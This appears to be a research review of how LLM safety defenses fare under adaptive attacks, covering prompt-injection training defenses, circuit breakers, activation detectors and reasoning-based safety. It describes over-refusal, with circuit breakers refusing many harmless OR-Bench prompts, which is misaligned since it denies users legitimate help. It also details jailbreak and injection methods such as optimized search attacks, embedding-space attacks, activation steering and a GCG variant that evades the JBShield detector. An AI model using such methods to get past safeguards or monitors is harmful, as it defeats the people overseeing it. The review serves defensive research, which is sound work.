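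The fixed AgentDojo attack had a published success rate of 2% against Meta-SecAlign, and Nasr and colleagues measured 5%. Their search attack succeeded in 96% of 80 AgentDojo scenarios, compared with 100% against the same Llama model without the defense. The training rarely stopped the search attack but did slow it, raising the median number of queries before the first success from 14 to 37.

The other three groups did little better:

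- **Prompting defenses** add instructions or markers to the prompt. The search attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against two of them, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, where fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time. A third, RPO, fell to reinforcement learning (98%) and to GCG (96%).
- **Filters** use a separate model to flag suspicious text. Three of the four let through more than 90% of attacks, and the fourth, PIGuard, let through 71%.
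- **Secret-knowledge defenses** run a hidden check that the attacker supposedly cannot anticipate. One, Data Sentinel, failed in every case. The other, MELON, runs the agent a second time with a different request and looks for repeated actions. The search attack beat it 76% of the time without knowing about the check and 95% of the time once the attacker knew how it worked.

An automated attacker can also score well in ways that show little about the defense. In an early StruQ experiment, the attacker could choose the target phrase as well as the injection, and it found that repeating a string many times made the model likely to echo it. Nasr and colleagues checked the reported attacks by hand to exclude such cases.

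### The explanation and its limits

Nasr and colleagues use a lesson from image research to explain why the trained defenses failed. A fixed set of attacks is small, so a model overfits to it, and a real attacker will always do something outside it. They say that meaningful robustness has come only from training against attacks optimized during the training itself, and only for the kinds of attack used there. *Learning to Inject* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from another reinforcement-learning attack on Meta-SecAlign. The model's ordinary performance was not severely degraded, which suggests that the attack found gaps in what the model had learned to reject.

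The results fit this explanation but don't test it, because Nasr and colleagues did not train a model inside the loop for comparison. They also found the same gap between fixed and adaptive attacks in a model that nobody had trained on a fixed set for the experiment. OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, with no added defense, resisted every fixed AgentDojo attack in their test, but the search attack succeeded in 75% of scenarios. Part of the gap must therefore come from the weakness of the fixed attacks, whatever the defense.

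The success rates cannot be used to rank the defenses. Nasr and colleagues kept each defense's original test where they could, so 100% on HarmBench and 96% on AgentDojo measure different things. They also chose the attack they thought most likely to work against each defense, which is a sensible way to look for a worst case but means the twelve defenses did not all face the same attacks.

The deliberately generous attack budget explains little of the high success rate against Meta-SecAlign, because half of the successful attacks needed no more than 37 queries. The paper gives no comparable figure for StruQ or circuit breakers.

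The choice of attack can matter more than the query budget. *PISmith* (2026) tested the 8B version of Meta-SecAlign on 13 benchmarks. Three search methods succeeded on average 11%, 16% and 21% of the time with a single attempt, which on their own would have suggested that the defense mostly worked. An earlier reinforcement-learning attack, RL-Hammer, succeeded 48% of the time. PISmith's own attacker, also trained by reinforcement learning, did better still and used fewer queries than the search methods.

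### A better training signal

Meta-SecAlign's developers accepted the result. Their revised paper says that Meta-SecAlign "cannot resist strong adaptive attacks" and cites Nasr and colleagues. In 2026 the team's Berkeley members published two new defenses, with somewhat different explanations of what had gone wrong.

Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026) blamed the training signal in *SecOPD*. DPO compares whole answers, but a model under attack often follows the user's instruction and then the injected one, so its answer is partly right. In SecOPD, the model answers an input that contains an injection. A frozen copy of the original model then scores every token of that answer, given the same input without the injection. Training encourages tokens to which the copy assigns high probability and discourages those that make sense only because of the injection.

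The training injections were still simple and fixed. Even so, when Peng and colleagues trained a separate PISmith attacker against each model, the attacks succeeded on 9.0% of SEP examples with SecOPD and 94.0% with Meta-SecAlign. Both defenses used Qwen3.6-27B, an open model from 2026. Attacks succeeded 61.2% of the time against a third version, which was trained with one reward for each whole answer and lost some of its ability to do agent tasks.

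SecOPD had resisted one strong adaptive attack without any attack in its training loop, which looked like a counterexample to the explanation from image research. But two months later, the group ran a version of Nasr and colleagues' search attack against SecOPD, and the attack succeeded 86.7% of the time.

### Putting the attack inside the loop

The search result comes from *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026), which attributes Meta-SecAlign's failure to weak training attacks and a loss function that limited the model.

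Chen and colleagues searched for stronger attacks during training. For each training example, an attacker model writes eight versions of the injection, the model being trained answers them all, and a judge scores the answers. The best version goes into the next round. After 30 rounds, or 240 attempts, the model trains on the strongest injection found. The process took 18 hours on 16 high-end graphics processors for Llama 3.1 8B. They then reused these injections to train Qwen3.6-27B, without searching again.

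They had also tried a faster method that optimizes the input vectors directly, but found it ineffective against prompt injection. Sheshadri and colleagues combined a similar attack with LAT.

DPO's loss compares the new model's behaviour with that of the original model, π₀, on the same injected input. This is a problem because the original model often follows the injected instruction. SecPO instead uses the original model's behaviour on the clean input, replacing π₀(y|x) with π₀(y|x_clean) in the formula.

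Suppose an injection shifts the original model's preference by 150 units of log-probability towards the wrong answer, and β is 0.1, as in the paper. Once training has undone 50 of those units, the expression inside σ in the DPO loss is 5, and the push to improve further has dropped below 1% of its maximum, although two thirds of the shift remains. In SecPO, the corresponding expression starts at −15 and has only reached −10 after the same correction, so the push is still almost at full strength. In actual training on the same data, DPO lowered the log-probability of the insecure answers to about −400, and SecPO lowered it to about −700.

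The table shows what each change contributed on SEP. The search attack had up to 800 attempts per example, and the trained PISmith attacker had ten.

| Model and attack | Meta-SecAlign | With optimized training attacks | With optimized attacks and the SecPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, search | 89.1% | 29.2% | 12.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, PISmith | 95.1% | 23.5% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, search | 93.7% | 60.9% | 13.3% |
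| Qwen3.6-27B, PISmith | 94.0% | 6.5% | 1.8% |

Training on stronger attacks clearly helped, as Nasr and colleagues' explanation predicts. It also helped SecOPD, where adding the optimized injections to the training data cut the search attack's success rate from 86.7% to 34.4%.

The Qwen results complicate the explanation. That model trained on a fixed set of attacks that had been optimized against a different, smaller model, yet with the SecPO loss it became about as resistant as the Llama model that faced new attacks throughout training. The two models differ in many other ways, so this is only suggestive, but the strength of the training attacks may matter more than whether they were optimized against the model being trained.

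In earlier image research, training on examples taken from other models helped against black-box attacks but not white-box ones. SecPO's main tests likewise assume an attacker without access to the weights, but Chen and colleagues also report that SecPO improves resistance to GCG.

Training a model against an attacker is not enough by itself. Chen and colleagues point to ARLAS, which trains a model against a reinforcement-learning attacker but had a reported gain of only about 1%, even against AgentDojo's weak fixed attacks. Other researchers are trying different attackers. *CoER* (2026) trains an attacker and a defender together, each against past opponents as well as the current one. *CoDeL* (2026) uses tree search to develop the attacks.

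*Heads of Security* (2026) changes the model's attention mechanism, the part that controls which earlier tokens influence the next one. RL-Hammer, an attacker trained against a version of Llama 3.3 70B with SecAlign training, succeeded 81.6% of the time against that version. The same attacks succeeded 1.2% of the time against a version with the new mechanism. The 1.2% measures how well those attacks transfer, and an attacker trained against the new mechanism could do better.

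More defense papers now train an attacker for each target. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) does this and adds a harder test in which the attacker has already been trained on the examples used for scoring.

Chen and colleagues reproduced Nasr and colleagues' search attack on AgentDojo with the original settings and the same 80 scenarios, and one of the attack's developers confirmed the reproduction. The attack succeeded in 81.3% of scenarios against the undefended Qwen model, 78.8% with Meta-SecAlign and 8.8% with SecPO. The SecPO model completed 90.7% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks, about the same as the original model. The average cost of a successful attack rose from $5.92 to $34.90.

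This is by far the best result so far for a defense of this kind, but it comes from the defense's own developers, and the attacks predate SecPO, so nobody had redesigned them to target its weaknesses. The method also doesn't carry over directly to jailbreaks, because it relies on a trusted request that remains after the injection is removed, and in a jailbreak the user's request is itself the attack.

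The injections that still worked against SecPO tended to present an unauthorized action as a necessary step in the user's task. Chen and colleagues examined 140 such successes on another set of agent tasks. In 75 of them, the agent also finished the user's task, so the user might not have noticed anything wrong.

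## Did circuit breakers stop attacks they were not trained on?

SecPO and latent adversarial training both depend on how well the attacks used in training represent those the model will meet later. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) tried to remove this dependence with a method that uses no attacks in training. It changes what happens inside the model when it starts to process harmful text, regardless of which prompt led there. They presented it as a defense against unforeseen attacks, so every later attack tests their main claim.

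### How representation rerouting works

The circuit-breaking technique in the paper is called representation rerouting. It trains a copy of the model and keeps the original frozen for comparison. The training data come in two sets:

- The **circuit breaker set** contains text that should trigger the disruption. Zou and colleagues had a model without safety training write harmful requests and harmful answers to them, and removed any that closely resembled HarmBench's standard requests. A model that already refuses well may never reach a harmful internal state when it reads such a request. For these models they deleted the request and kept the answer, so that the model processes harmful text as if something had already got past its refusals.
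- The **retain set** contains text that the model should process as before: ordinary conversations, harmless questions that look harmful and, for Llama 3, extra examples of refusals.

Each of the 150 training steps works as follows:

1. Draw a batch x_s from the circuit breaker set and a batch x_r from the retain set.
2. Run both batches through the original model and the copy, and record their internal activations, rep_orig and rep_cb.
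3. Compute the rerouting loss, L_s = ReLU(cos(rep_orig(x_s), rep_cb(x_s))).
4. Compute the retain loss, L_r = ‖rep_orig(x_r) − rep_cb(x_r)‖₂.
5. Adjust the copy to reduce c_s·L_s + c_r·L_r.

The cosine is 1 when two sets of activations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Lowering L_s therefore turns the copy's activations on harmful text away from the original model's. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so turning them past a right angle doesn't lower L_s any further. L_r is the distance between the old and new activations on harmless text, and keeping it small preserves the model's ordinary behaviour.

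At training step t of T, the weight on disruption is c_s = α(1 − t/2T) and the weight on retention is c_r = α·t/2T. For Llama 3, Zou and colleagues set α to 10, so the weight on disruption falls from 10 to 5 while the weight on retention rises from 0 to 5. They applied the rerouting loss at layers 10 and 20, and training took 20 minutes on one graphics processor.

The paper that introduced circuit breakers argues that they should protect against unseen attacks because the internal states behind a harmful answer are "independent of any attack capable of eliciting it". Many prompts can lead to the same harmful answer, but on this argument the model must pass through those states to write it. A defender then needs examples of harmful outputs, which are easier to cover than all the inputs that could produce them. An attacker also has to keep control for the whole length of the answer, so the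 defense has a chance to interrupt at every token.

The weak point of circuit breakers is that training turns the model away from the activations it had on a particular collection of texts, and other activations may produce the same harmful output. The original paper contains some evidence of this. Zou and colleagues trained separate models on six categories of harm, and protection in a new category depended largely on how similar it was to the training category.

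### The original results

Zou and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, which are obsolete as products but still common in research on these defenses. The table shows attack success rates on HarmBench requests, followed by scores on two sets of capability tests.

| Test | Mistral | Mistral with circuit breakers | Llama 3 | Llama 3 with circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 57.8% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
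| Attacker model that revises its prompts (PAIR) | 69.5% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| GCG | 88.7% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| Attacker writes the opening of the answer | 95.0% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% |
| Embedding-space attack | 92.1% | 15.7% | 80.4% | 9.6% |
| Steering of internal activations | 73.7% | 6.2% | 91.2% | 8.7% |
| Average of all ten tests | 76.7% | 9.8% | 38.1% | 3.8% |
| MT-Bench (conversation, out of 10) | 7.60 | 7.53 | 8.05 | 8.00 |
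| Open LLM (knowledge and reasoning) | 65.4 | 65.4 | 68.8 | 68.3 |

Circuit breakers compared especially well with R2D2, HarmBench's adversarially trained Mistral model, giving much broader protection with almost no measured loss of capability. R2D2 had trained against GCG and resisted it slightly better than the circuit-breaker model did, with GCG succeeding 7.8% of the time. But PAIR still succeeded against R2D2 59.9% of the time, and R2D2's MT-Bench score had dropped to 6.00.

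Circuit breakers also reduced harmful responses outside text chat. A model that accepts images gave harmful answers to 14.3% of attacks using pictures altered with PGD, down from 91.0% without circuit breakers. In a test where agents were forced to begin their reply with a function call, they complied with 14% of harmful requests, down from 82%. Cygnet, a version of Llama 3 that combined circuit breakers with other methods, gave harmful answers an average of 0.8% of the time across the ten text tests, but human attackers soon got past it.

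These were strong results on a wide set of attacks, but the attacks used settings chosen for other models. The table also shows that, against the defended Mistral, PAIR succeeded more often with only text access than the embedding-space attack did with white-box access. This is one of the warning signs from image research, and it suggests that the embedding-space attack was probably searching badly.

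### Repairing the embedding-space attack

A language model first converts each input token into a vector, a list of numbers. An embedding-space attack adds extra vectors to the request and optimizes them directly. Zou and colleagues used the same token-forcing objective for their version as GCG uses. Because the vectors don't have to match real tokens, the attack can adjust them in small steps along the gradient, as PGD does with pixels.

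Leo Schwinn and Simon Geisler repeated this attack on the two released models in 2024. Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, count only three modifications to the original attack:

| Version of the attack | Mistral with circuit breakers | Llama 3 with circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.7% | 9.6% |
| New optimizer and starting point | 57.2% | 51.7% |
| The same, with several generations per attack | 100% | 100% |

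The original attack moved each number in proportion to its gradient, so its success depended heavily on the learning rate, the constant that scales the steps. The search barely moved if the rate was too small and overshot if it was too large. Schwinn and Geisler's new optimizer used only the sign of the gradient, so every number moved by the same fixed amount, as in the standard PGD attack on images.

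The new starting point matters because a gradient-based search can get stuck, and where it gets stuck depends on where it starts. Schwinn and Geisler report a combined gain of about 42 percentage points on each model from these two changes. They did no further tuning, and the changes required no extra computation.

The remaining gain came from judging several generations for each attack instead of one, and counting a request as broken if any of the answers was harmful. This rule is reasonable when an attacker can try again, but it raises the attack success rate for any model that sometimes gives harmful answers. The 57.2% and 51.7% rates are a fairer comparison with the original figures.

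Strong embedding-space attacks also reach a 100% success rate against ordinary models, so circuit breakers offered no measurable protection under this threat model and counting rule.

The result matters less in practice. Zou and colleagues describe the embedding-space attack as an unrealistically strong threat model, and Schwinn and Geisler also call access to embeddings unrealistic for closed models, whose users can submit only text. Someone with an open model's weights can usually remove its refusals more easily by fine-tuning. But Zou and colleagues had included embedding-space attacks as a proxy for the worst case and had argued that their method worked regardless of the attack. The repaired attack refutes that claim, though it does not show what a user limited to text could do.

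### Judging answers instead of openings

GCG, a prompt-based attack, can get a model to begin with the opening it aims for and still not get a harmful answer. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger et al., 2025) describes a case where GCG raised the probability of the chosen opening above 60%, but the model then completed the sentence harmlessly. Circuit breakers make the attack more likely to fail in this way because they can interrupt an answer after it has begun.

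The research group Confirm Labs had already found that the choice of opening mattered. *Breaking Circuit Breakers* (2024) describes the group's attack on the defended Llama 3, which failed with three more generic openings and then worked with one specific to the requested content. The group tested only one request, so the result shows that a working prompt exists but gives little evidence of how often the approach would succeed. Geisler and colleagues later reached a 14% success rate with openings fitted to the model, compared with 2% for the standard ones.

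Confirm Labs also tried an attack that did not depend on the opening. It starts with a version of the model that has been made more toxic, then searches for a prompt that gives the original model similar internal activations. The search requires white-box access, but the finished attack is ordinary text. Confirm Labs reports that the attack broke circuit breakers easily, even when the prompt also had to read fluently. The result counts directly against the reasoning behind the defense, because the search looks for text that leads the model back into harmful internal states.

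Geisler and colleagues removed the fixed opening from the objective. Their attack looks for a prompt x that maximizes the expected harmfulness of the model's answers y:

max over x of E[ R(y) ], with y drawn from the model's answers to x

R(y) is a score between 0 and 1 from HarmBench's judge. Nobody can compute this average over every possible answer, so the attack estimates it from up to four answers at each step: a fixed example of a suitable answer, a random answer from the model, the model's most likely answer, and the most likely harmful answer found so far. Each answer's weight is its score minus the average of the other scores. For example, if three answers score 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, their weights are 0.75, −0.3 and −0.45, so the search changes the prompt to make the first answer more likely and the other two less likely. The attack uses this method, called REINFORCE, in place of GCG's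 objective and keeps GCG's way of choosing and testing new tokens mostly the same.

The new objective raised GCG's success rate against the undefended Llama 3 from 35% to 73% on 200 HarmBench requests. It raised the rate against circuit breakers from 2% to 23%.

The paper's abstract gives a higher figure for circuit breakers, 50%, from a different experiment. Geisler and colleagues first attacked the undefended Llama 3, then used its most harmful answers as the fixed examples when attacking the defended model. They had such answers only for requests on which the first attack had succeeded, so the 50% excludes the rest. If every excluded request had failed against circuit breakers, the rate for all 200 requests would be around 35%. An attacker could realistically use this approach against an open model with an undefended version available, but 23% is the figure to compare with the original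 2%.

The reinforcement-learning attack by Nasr and colleagues later reached 100% against circuit breakers.

### Were the harmful answers any use?

Circuit breakers work partly by making harmful answers incoherent, so a judge that rewards a harmful opening can miss their effect. Geisler and colleagues noticed that successful attacks often produced stuttering text late in the answer. In *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) ran an embedding-space attack on 41 requests with six settings and kept the most harmful answer to each request. HarmBench's judge rated 90% of the attacks on circuit breakers as successful. The StrongREJECT judge, which gives more weight to whether an answer is useful, rated 29% as successful. For the undefended Llama 3, the figures were 100% and 90%.

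The two judges also gave different results for the REINFORCE attack, which succeeded against circuit breakers on 13.8% of 80 requests according to HarmBench and 3.8% according to StrongREJECT. Simko and colleagues suspect that the HarmBench judge's verdict often depends on only the first few words of an answer. Circuit breakers may therefore have provided some protection by damaging the answers, even when the reported attack success rate was close to 100%.

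A stronger attack on the model's activations removed most of this advantage. Chen, Dong and Xie (2026), in *Adaptive Probe-based Steering for Robust LLM Jailbreaking*, attacked twelve models with added safety training, including two with circuit breakers. Steering means adding a vector to a model's internal activations while it runs, to push it towards some behaviour. Zou and colleagues had tested a version of this and reported success rates below 10%. The new version works in four steps:

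1. Train a simple classifier at each layer to distinguish the activations on 50 harmful requests from those on 50 harmless ones. The classifier gives a direction in which to push.
2. Push the model just across the boundary between the two groups, let it answer the harmful requests, and have a judge score the answers.
3. Add the new activations to the training data, labelled according to whether the model complied, and retrain the classifiers. Repeat this for 20 rounds.
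4. Set the strength of the push separately for each layer, based on the activations seen so far.

The repeated scoring matters because a classifier trained only on harmful and harmless requests may learn to distinguish their topics instead of distinguishing compliance from refusal. The extra rounds of scoring raised the attack's average harmfulness scores against Llama 3 with circuit breakers from 10–26% to 70–91%, depending on the judge.

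Chen, Dong and Xie also steered the activations at every token, including the prompt tokens. Circuit-breaker training changes the activations on the user's text as well as on the answer, so an attacker who steers only the answer's activations leaves part of the defense in place.

The table shows average harmfulness scores over 200 requests for the representation-based defenses and two defenses trained against attacks. RepBend is a later variant of circuit breakers.

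| Defended model | StrongREJECT, fine-tuned judge | HarmBench judge | StrongREJECT, rubric judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers, Llama 3 | 70% | 83% | 91% |
| Circuit breakers, Mistral | 72% | 81% | 95% |
| RepBend, Llama 3 | 71% | 86% | 98% |
| RepBend, Mistral | 58% | 63% | 85% |
| Latent adversarial training, Llama 3 | 71% | 82% | 98% |
| R2D2 (trained against GCG) | 31% | 41% | 64% |

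The search used data labeled by the fine-tuned StrongREJECT judge, so it might have exploited that judge's mistakes, but the other two judges gave even higher scores. All three judges' scores depend heavily on whether an answer is helpful, so incoherent text is unlikely to explain the result. The attack is limited to models whose weights are available, because the attacker must be able to change the model's activations. It doesn't require gradients or examples of harmful answers.

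R2D2's better scores were misleading because it often refused harmless requests too, which left the classifiers with poor examples of normal compliance. Chen, Dong and Xie adjusted the attack by dropping the harmless requests that R2D2 refused, using activations from its answers, and labelling examples more strictly. The attack's scores then rose to between 74% and 87%.

### Refusals of harmless requests

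The capability benchmarks in the original paper contained few requests that a model might refuse. Zou and colleagues measured over-refusal separately with 500 non-toxic requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Circuit breakers raised the refusal rate from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama 3 and from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral. R2D2, an adversarially trained model, refused 10.6% of the requests.

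Confirm Labs used OR-Bench instead, a set of about 80,000 harmless prompts on sensitive subjects. Cui and colleagues (2025), in *OR-Bench*, built it to measure over-refusal, and had compared 32 models on it. In Confirm Labs' test on a sample of these prompts, Llama 3's refusal rate rose from 4% to 38.5% with circuit breakers. To explain the difference from the WildChat result, a member of the group ran five models on both kinds of request:

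| Model | Refusals on 200 WildChat requests | Refusals on OR-Bench sample |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 5.5% | 4% |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | 9% | 38.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 20% | 9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18.5% | 4.5% |
| GPT-4o | 2.5% | 1.5% |

The original claim about ordinary chat therefore held up on a second sample. But many of the WildChat refusals had little to do with danger. For example, Claude declined to write stories with copyrighted characters, and the automatic check counted some requests for clarification as refusals. On prompts chosen because they resemble harmful ones, the model with circuit breakers refused much more often than any of the others.

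The model with circuit breakers seemed to react strongly to certain words and subjects. It refused to respond to a request for help getting medical treatment while staying within the law, and to a remark about a neighbour who dealt drugs. But it also caught harmful requests that used euphemisms or were in French, so it was not simply matching keywords.

How serious these refusals are depends on the use. Few people phrase harmless requests so suspiciously, and a developer might accept some of them in return for better protection, but a nurse or a security researcher could run into them every day.

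Part of the improvement from circuit breakers may also have come from refusing more borderline requests. Zou and colleagues made one comparison at a similar refusal rate. They trained a small classifier to monitor Llama 3's activations and stop the answer if it detected harm, and set it to refuse as many WildChat requests as the model with circuit breakers did. Over five tests, attacks succeeded 6.8% of the time with the classifier and 3.1% with circuit breakers, compared with 32.6% for the original model. Both methods clearly did more than raise refusals on ordinary chat, but matching them on WildChat does not show how often either refuses OR-Bench requests.

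### Later representation-based defenses

RepBend, introduced in *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety* (2025), measures the change in activations by distance instead of angle, and also pushes the activations on different harmful texts towards each other. The paper reports reductions in attack success of up to 95% with minimal loss of general ability. But Simko and colleagues found that the released Llama 3 model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, had fallen from 75% to 49%. Circuit breakers had left it unchanged.

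Simko and colleagues then proposed a defense of their own that uses a triplet loss, a method from face recognition. For harmful text, the loss is:

ReLU( d(new, centre) − d(new, old) + m )

"New" means the defended model's activations, "old" means the original model's activations on the same text, and "centre" means the average of the new activations across harmful texts. d is a distance function. The loss reaches zero once the new activations are closer to the centre than to the old ones by a margin m. A corresponding loss keeps harmless activations near their old values and away from the centre. Circuit breakers have no term that separates harmful from harmless activations in this way.

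One version also brings an attack back into the training loop. A small network added inside the model learns to alter activations so that the model produces harmful answers, and the defense uses the altered activations as harder training examples. The attacking network is retrained as the model changes.

Simko and colleagues compared the defenses on Llama 3, with these attack success rates under the two judges:

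| Defense | REINFORCE attack: HarmBench | REINFORCE attack: StrongREJECT | Embedding-space attack: HarmBench | Embedding-space attack: StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 40.0% | 100% | 90.2% |
| Circuit breakers | 13.8% | 3.8% | 90.2% | 29.3% |
| RepBend | 11.3% | 6.3% | 73.2% | 39.0% |
| Triplet loss | 0% | 0% | 65.9% | 12.2% |
| Triplet loss with attacks in training | 3.8% | 2.5% | 75.6% | 4.9% |

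Circuit breakers did better than RepBend under one setting of the embedding-space attack and worse under another, so testing only one of the six settings could mislead. In the first case, StrongREJECT counted 20% of attacks on RepBend and 2% of attacks on circuit breakers as successful. In the second, the rates were 2% for RepBend and 12% for circuit breakers.

Simko and colleagues tested several settings and a newer objective, which is better than the testing in most defense papers, and their triplet method kept Llama 3's general abilities almost intact. However, they used existing attacks and did not design one around the triplet loss. They acknowledge that more settings and more attempts could produce high success rates, and their results on Mistral were weaker. The twelve models that Chen, Dong and Xie steered included RepBend but not the triplet models. RepBend's high scores in that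 attack are a reason for caution about the others.

Other defenses monitor the model's activations for signs of an attack without changing the model. Zou and colleagues had warned that their own classifier faced an easier test than circuit breakers, because the attacker did not know about it. JBShield's developers did test their more elaborate detector against an attack adapted to it. JBShield flags a prompt only when two patterns are both strong enough, one associated with harmful subjects and the other with jailbreaks. They changed GCG's objective to weaken the first pattern and strengthen the second, and reported an attack success rate of 0% on Llama 3.

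JBShield flags a prompt only if it detects both a harmful subject and a jailbreak pattern, so an attacker needs to hide only one of them. Derya and Sunar designed a stronger attack to exploit this. They changed GCG's objective to suppress the internal direction that leads the model to refuse and to keep JBShield's score for harmful subjects low. The jailbreak pattern stayed strong, but the detector no longer flagged the prompts. The attack succeeded 46.2% of the time on average across five configurations, and up to 53.4%. Recalibrating the detector with more examples did not fix the weakness. Against the full JBShield system, which also changes the model's activations to restore refusals, the attack succeeded up to 30.7% of the time.

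They then built a replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV). It measures how strongly the refusal direction appears at several layers and token positions, which gives 15 numbers for each prompt. It flags prompts whose numbers differ too much from those of normal prompts, which include both harmless and openly harmful ones. An attacker now has to suppress refusal while keeping these numbers normal, but suppressing refusal changes them.

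Derya and Sunar also designed an attack on RTV for an attacker with full white-box knowledge of it. The best version succeeded 7% of the time and needed 13 times as much computation. Watching many measurements at once is not sufficient by itself. They cite earlier attacks by Bailey and colleagues that got past detectors applying the same statistical test to thousands of raw activations. RTV's result is more encouraging than a low success rate for unchanged attacks, but it comes from the defense's own developers and covers only GCG-style attacks. A person or an attacker model that persuades the target in ordinary language might not leave the same pattern.

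## Does reasoning about safety before answering hold up?

Circuit breakers protect best against text that resembles their training data. Developers hope reasoning-based defenses will depend less on training examples, because the model uses a chain of thought (its written reasoning) to work out which safety rules apply before it answers.

### Rules instead of examples

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) gives two reasons why ordinary safety training fails. The model has to answer immediately, so it can't think through difficult cases. It also never sees the safety rules and has to infer them from examples that raters or other models labeled using those rules.

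A model trained to refuse harmful prompts can learn to do so by recognizing what those prompts usually look like. *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* (2025) reports that direct refusal training leads models to rely on such "superficial shortcuts". Training a model to reason about each request from safety guidelines significantly improved its resistance to unfamiliar attacks.

In an example from OpenAI, a user wrote to o1, an early reasoning model, in a simple cipher and asked how to take payments for a website without the police tracing them. Safety training often fails to cover ciphers that a model can read, so a model that had only learned to refuse familiar wordings might well have answered. Instead, o1 deciphered the message in its chain of thought, compared the request with OpenAI's policy and refused.

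Reasoning is not enough by itself. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) list four conditions for safe behaviour under attack. The model must be able to tell apart the parts of its input, such as instructions and data. Written safety rules must cover the case. The model must know those rules, and it must be able to apply them to prompts unlike those in its training. They found that more reasoning helps the model apply the rules, but they say it has no bearing on the other three conditions.

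### Deliberative alignment and its original results

Deliberative alignment is OpenAI's method for teaching a model to reason about safety rules. It has four steps:

1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. Give a model prompts together with the safety rules relevant to each, and have it write chains of thought and answers. Another model, which can also see the rules, filters out the bad ones.
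3. Remove the rules from the prompts and fine-tune the model on the remaining examples. The chains of thought still discuss the rules, so the model learns to recall them unprompted.
4. Improve the reasoning with reinforcement learning, using rewards from a model that can see the rules.

OpenAI reported that o1 was better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro both at refusing jailbreaks from the StrongREJECT benchmark and at answering harmless requests that look harmful. The gain on jailbreaks therefore did not come from refusing more harmless requests. OpenAI also claimed "strong generalization to out-of-distribution safety scenarios", meaning situations unlike those in training.

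In *On Deliberative Alignment*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought the results were better than expected, but noted that the test used jailbreaks designed against models without deliberative alignment. He thought new ones aimed at o1's chain of thought were likely to follow.

In August 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models trained with deliberative alignment, gpt-oss-20b and the larger gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card* gives the share of answers that an automated grader did not find unsafe. The ranges below run from the worst category of harm to the best:

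| Test | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Standard harmful requests | 94.7–100% | 96.7–100% |
| Known jailbreaks | 96.0–98.2% | 97.9–99.3% |
| Harder conversations that resemble real use | 65.6–95.1% | 69.2–96.7% |

The known jailbreaks caused fewer failures than the harder conversations, which often run over many turns and are less direct. In those conversations, the models did worst on non-violent crime, where about a third of the answers were unsafe. OpenAI chose the conversations to be difficult, so they don't measure how often the models fail in ordinary use. Still, the results show that a model can score 98% on old jailbreaks and much lower on other inputs.

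OpenAI described the gpt-oss models only as "relatively robust to known jailbreaks". The o1 system card had also limited its claim to known jailbreaks, and it called for extensive stress-testing. A successful adaptive attack would count against the broader claim about generalization without contradicting these statements.

### Attacks designed for reasoning models

In *Strong but Brittle*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2025) designed four attacks that target the transition from reasoning to answering in reasoning models. They published the first version in October 2025 and later added newer models. The main tests covered seven open-weight models: the two gpt-oss models, versions of Qwen3, Phi-4 and DeepSeek-R1, and two models from research on reasoning-based defenses, TARS and SafeChain. The tests used 1,883 harmful requests from five benchmarks, including HarmBench.

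Chen and colleagues scored each attack in four ways and averaged the results. They searched the answers for refusal phrases, ran two automated judges (Llama Guard and HarmBench's), and counted any answer that scored above 0.1 on StrongREJECT's scale from 0 to 1. They also reported the average StrongREJECT score as a separate "harm score". They scored only the final answers and ignored any harmful text in the chain of thought.

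The gpt-oss models refused nearly all the requests when Chen and colleagues asked directly. Three earlier attacks on reasoning models did somewhat better, and the best succeeded around 30% of the time. The new attacks exceeded 90% on both gpt-oss models, and the larger model was no safer than the smaller one. These attacks also took little effort, since most used a single prompt with no revisions.

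The gpt-oss models had little protection without their safety reasoning. To confirm that this reasoning determined the outcome, Chen and colleagues took a run in which gpt-oss-20b complied and replaced its activations at the reasoning stage with those from a run in which it refused. The outcome changed for all 50 prompts they tried.

Some of the success rates overstate the harm. The averaged success rate gives credit for any answer without a refusal phrase, even if it is little use to an attacker. One white-box attack succeeded against gpt-oss-20b 67–75% of the time, depending on the benchmark, but its harm scores were only 23–38%. This is less of a problem for the strongest attack, which had harm scores of 65–78% when Chen and colleagues ran it on gpt-oss through a hosting service.

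The results also varied a lot between models. The strongest attack succeeded 95% of the time against TARS and 98% against SafeChain, and both had refused every direct request. For the other three models, the paper reports much lower figures, which appear to be harm scores:

| Model | Strongest new attack | Three earlier attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (4B) | 28–42% | 22–37% |
| Phi-4 | 28–74% | 16–29% |
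| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 8B) | 43–55% | 35–49% |

On Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, the new attack was only slightly better than the old ones. The simplest attack, which is designed only to prevent the safety reasoning, scored at most 4% on Phi-4. Chen and colleagues interpret this as evidence that Phi-4 can still refuse without reasoning first. The conclusion that little protection remains is therefore well supported for gpt-oss, TARS and SafeChain, but does not hold for every reasoning model.

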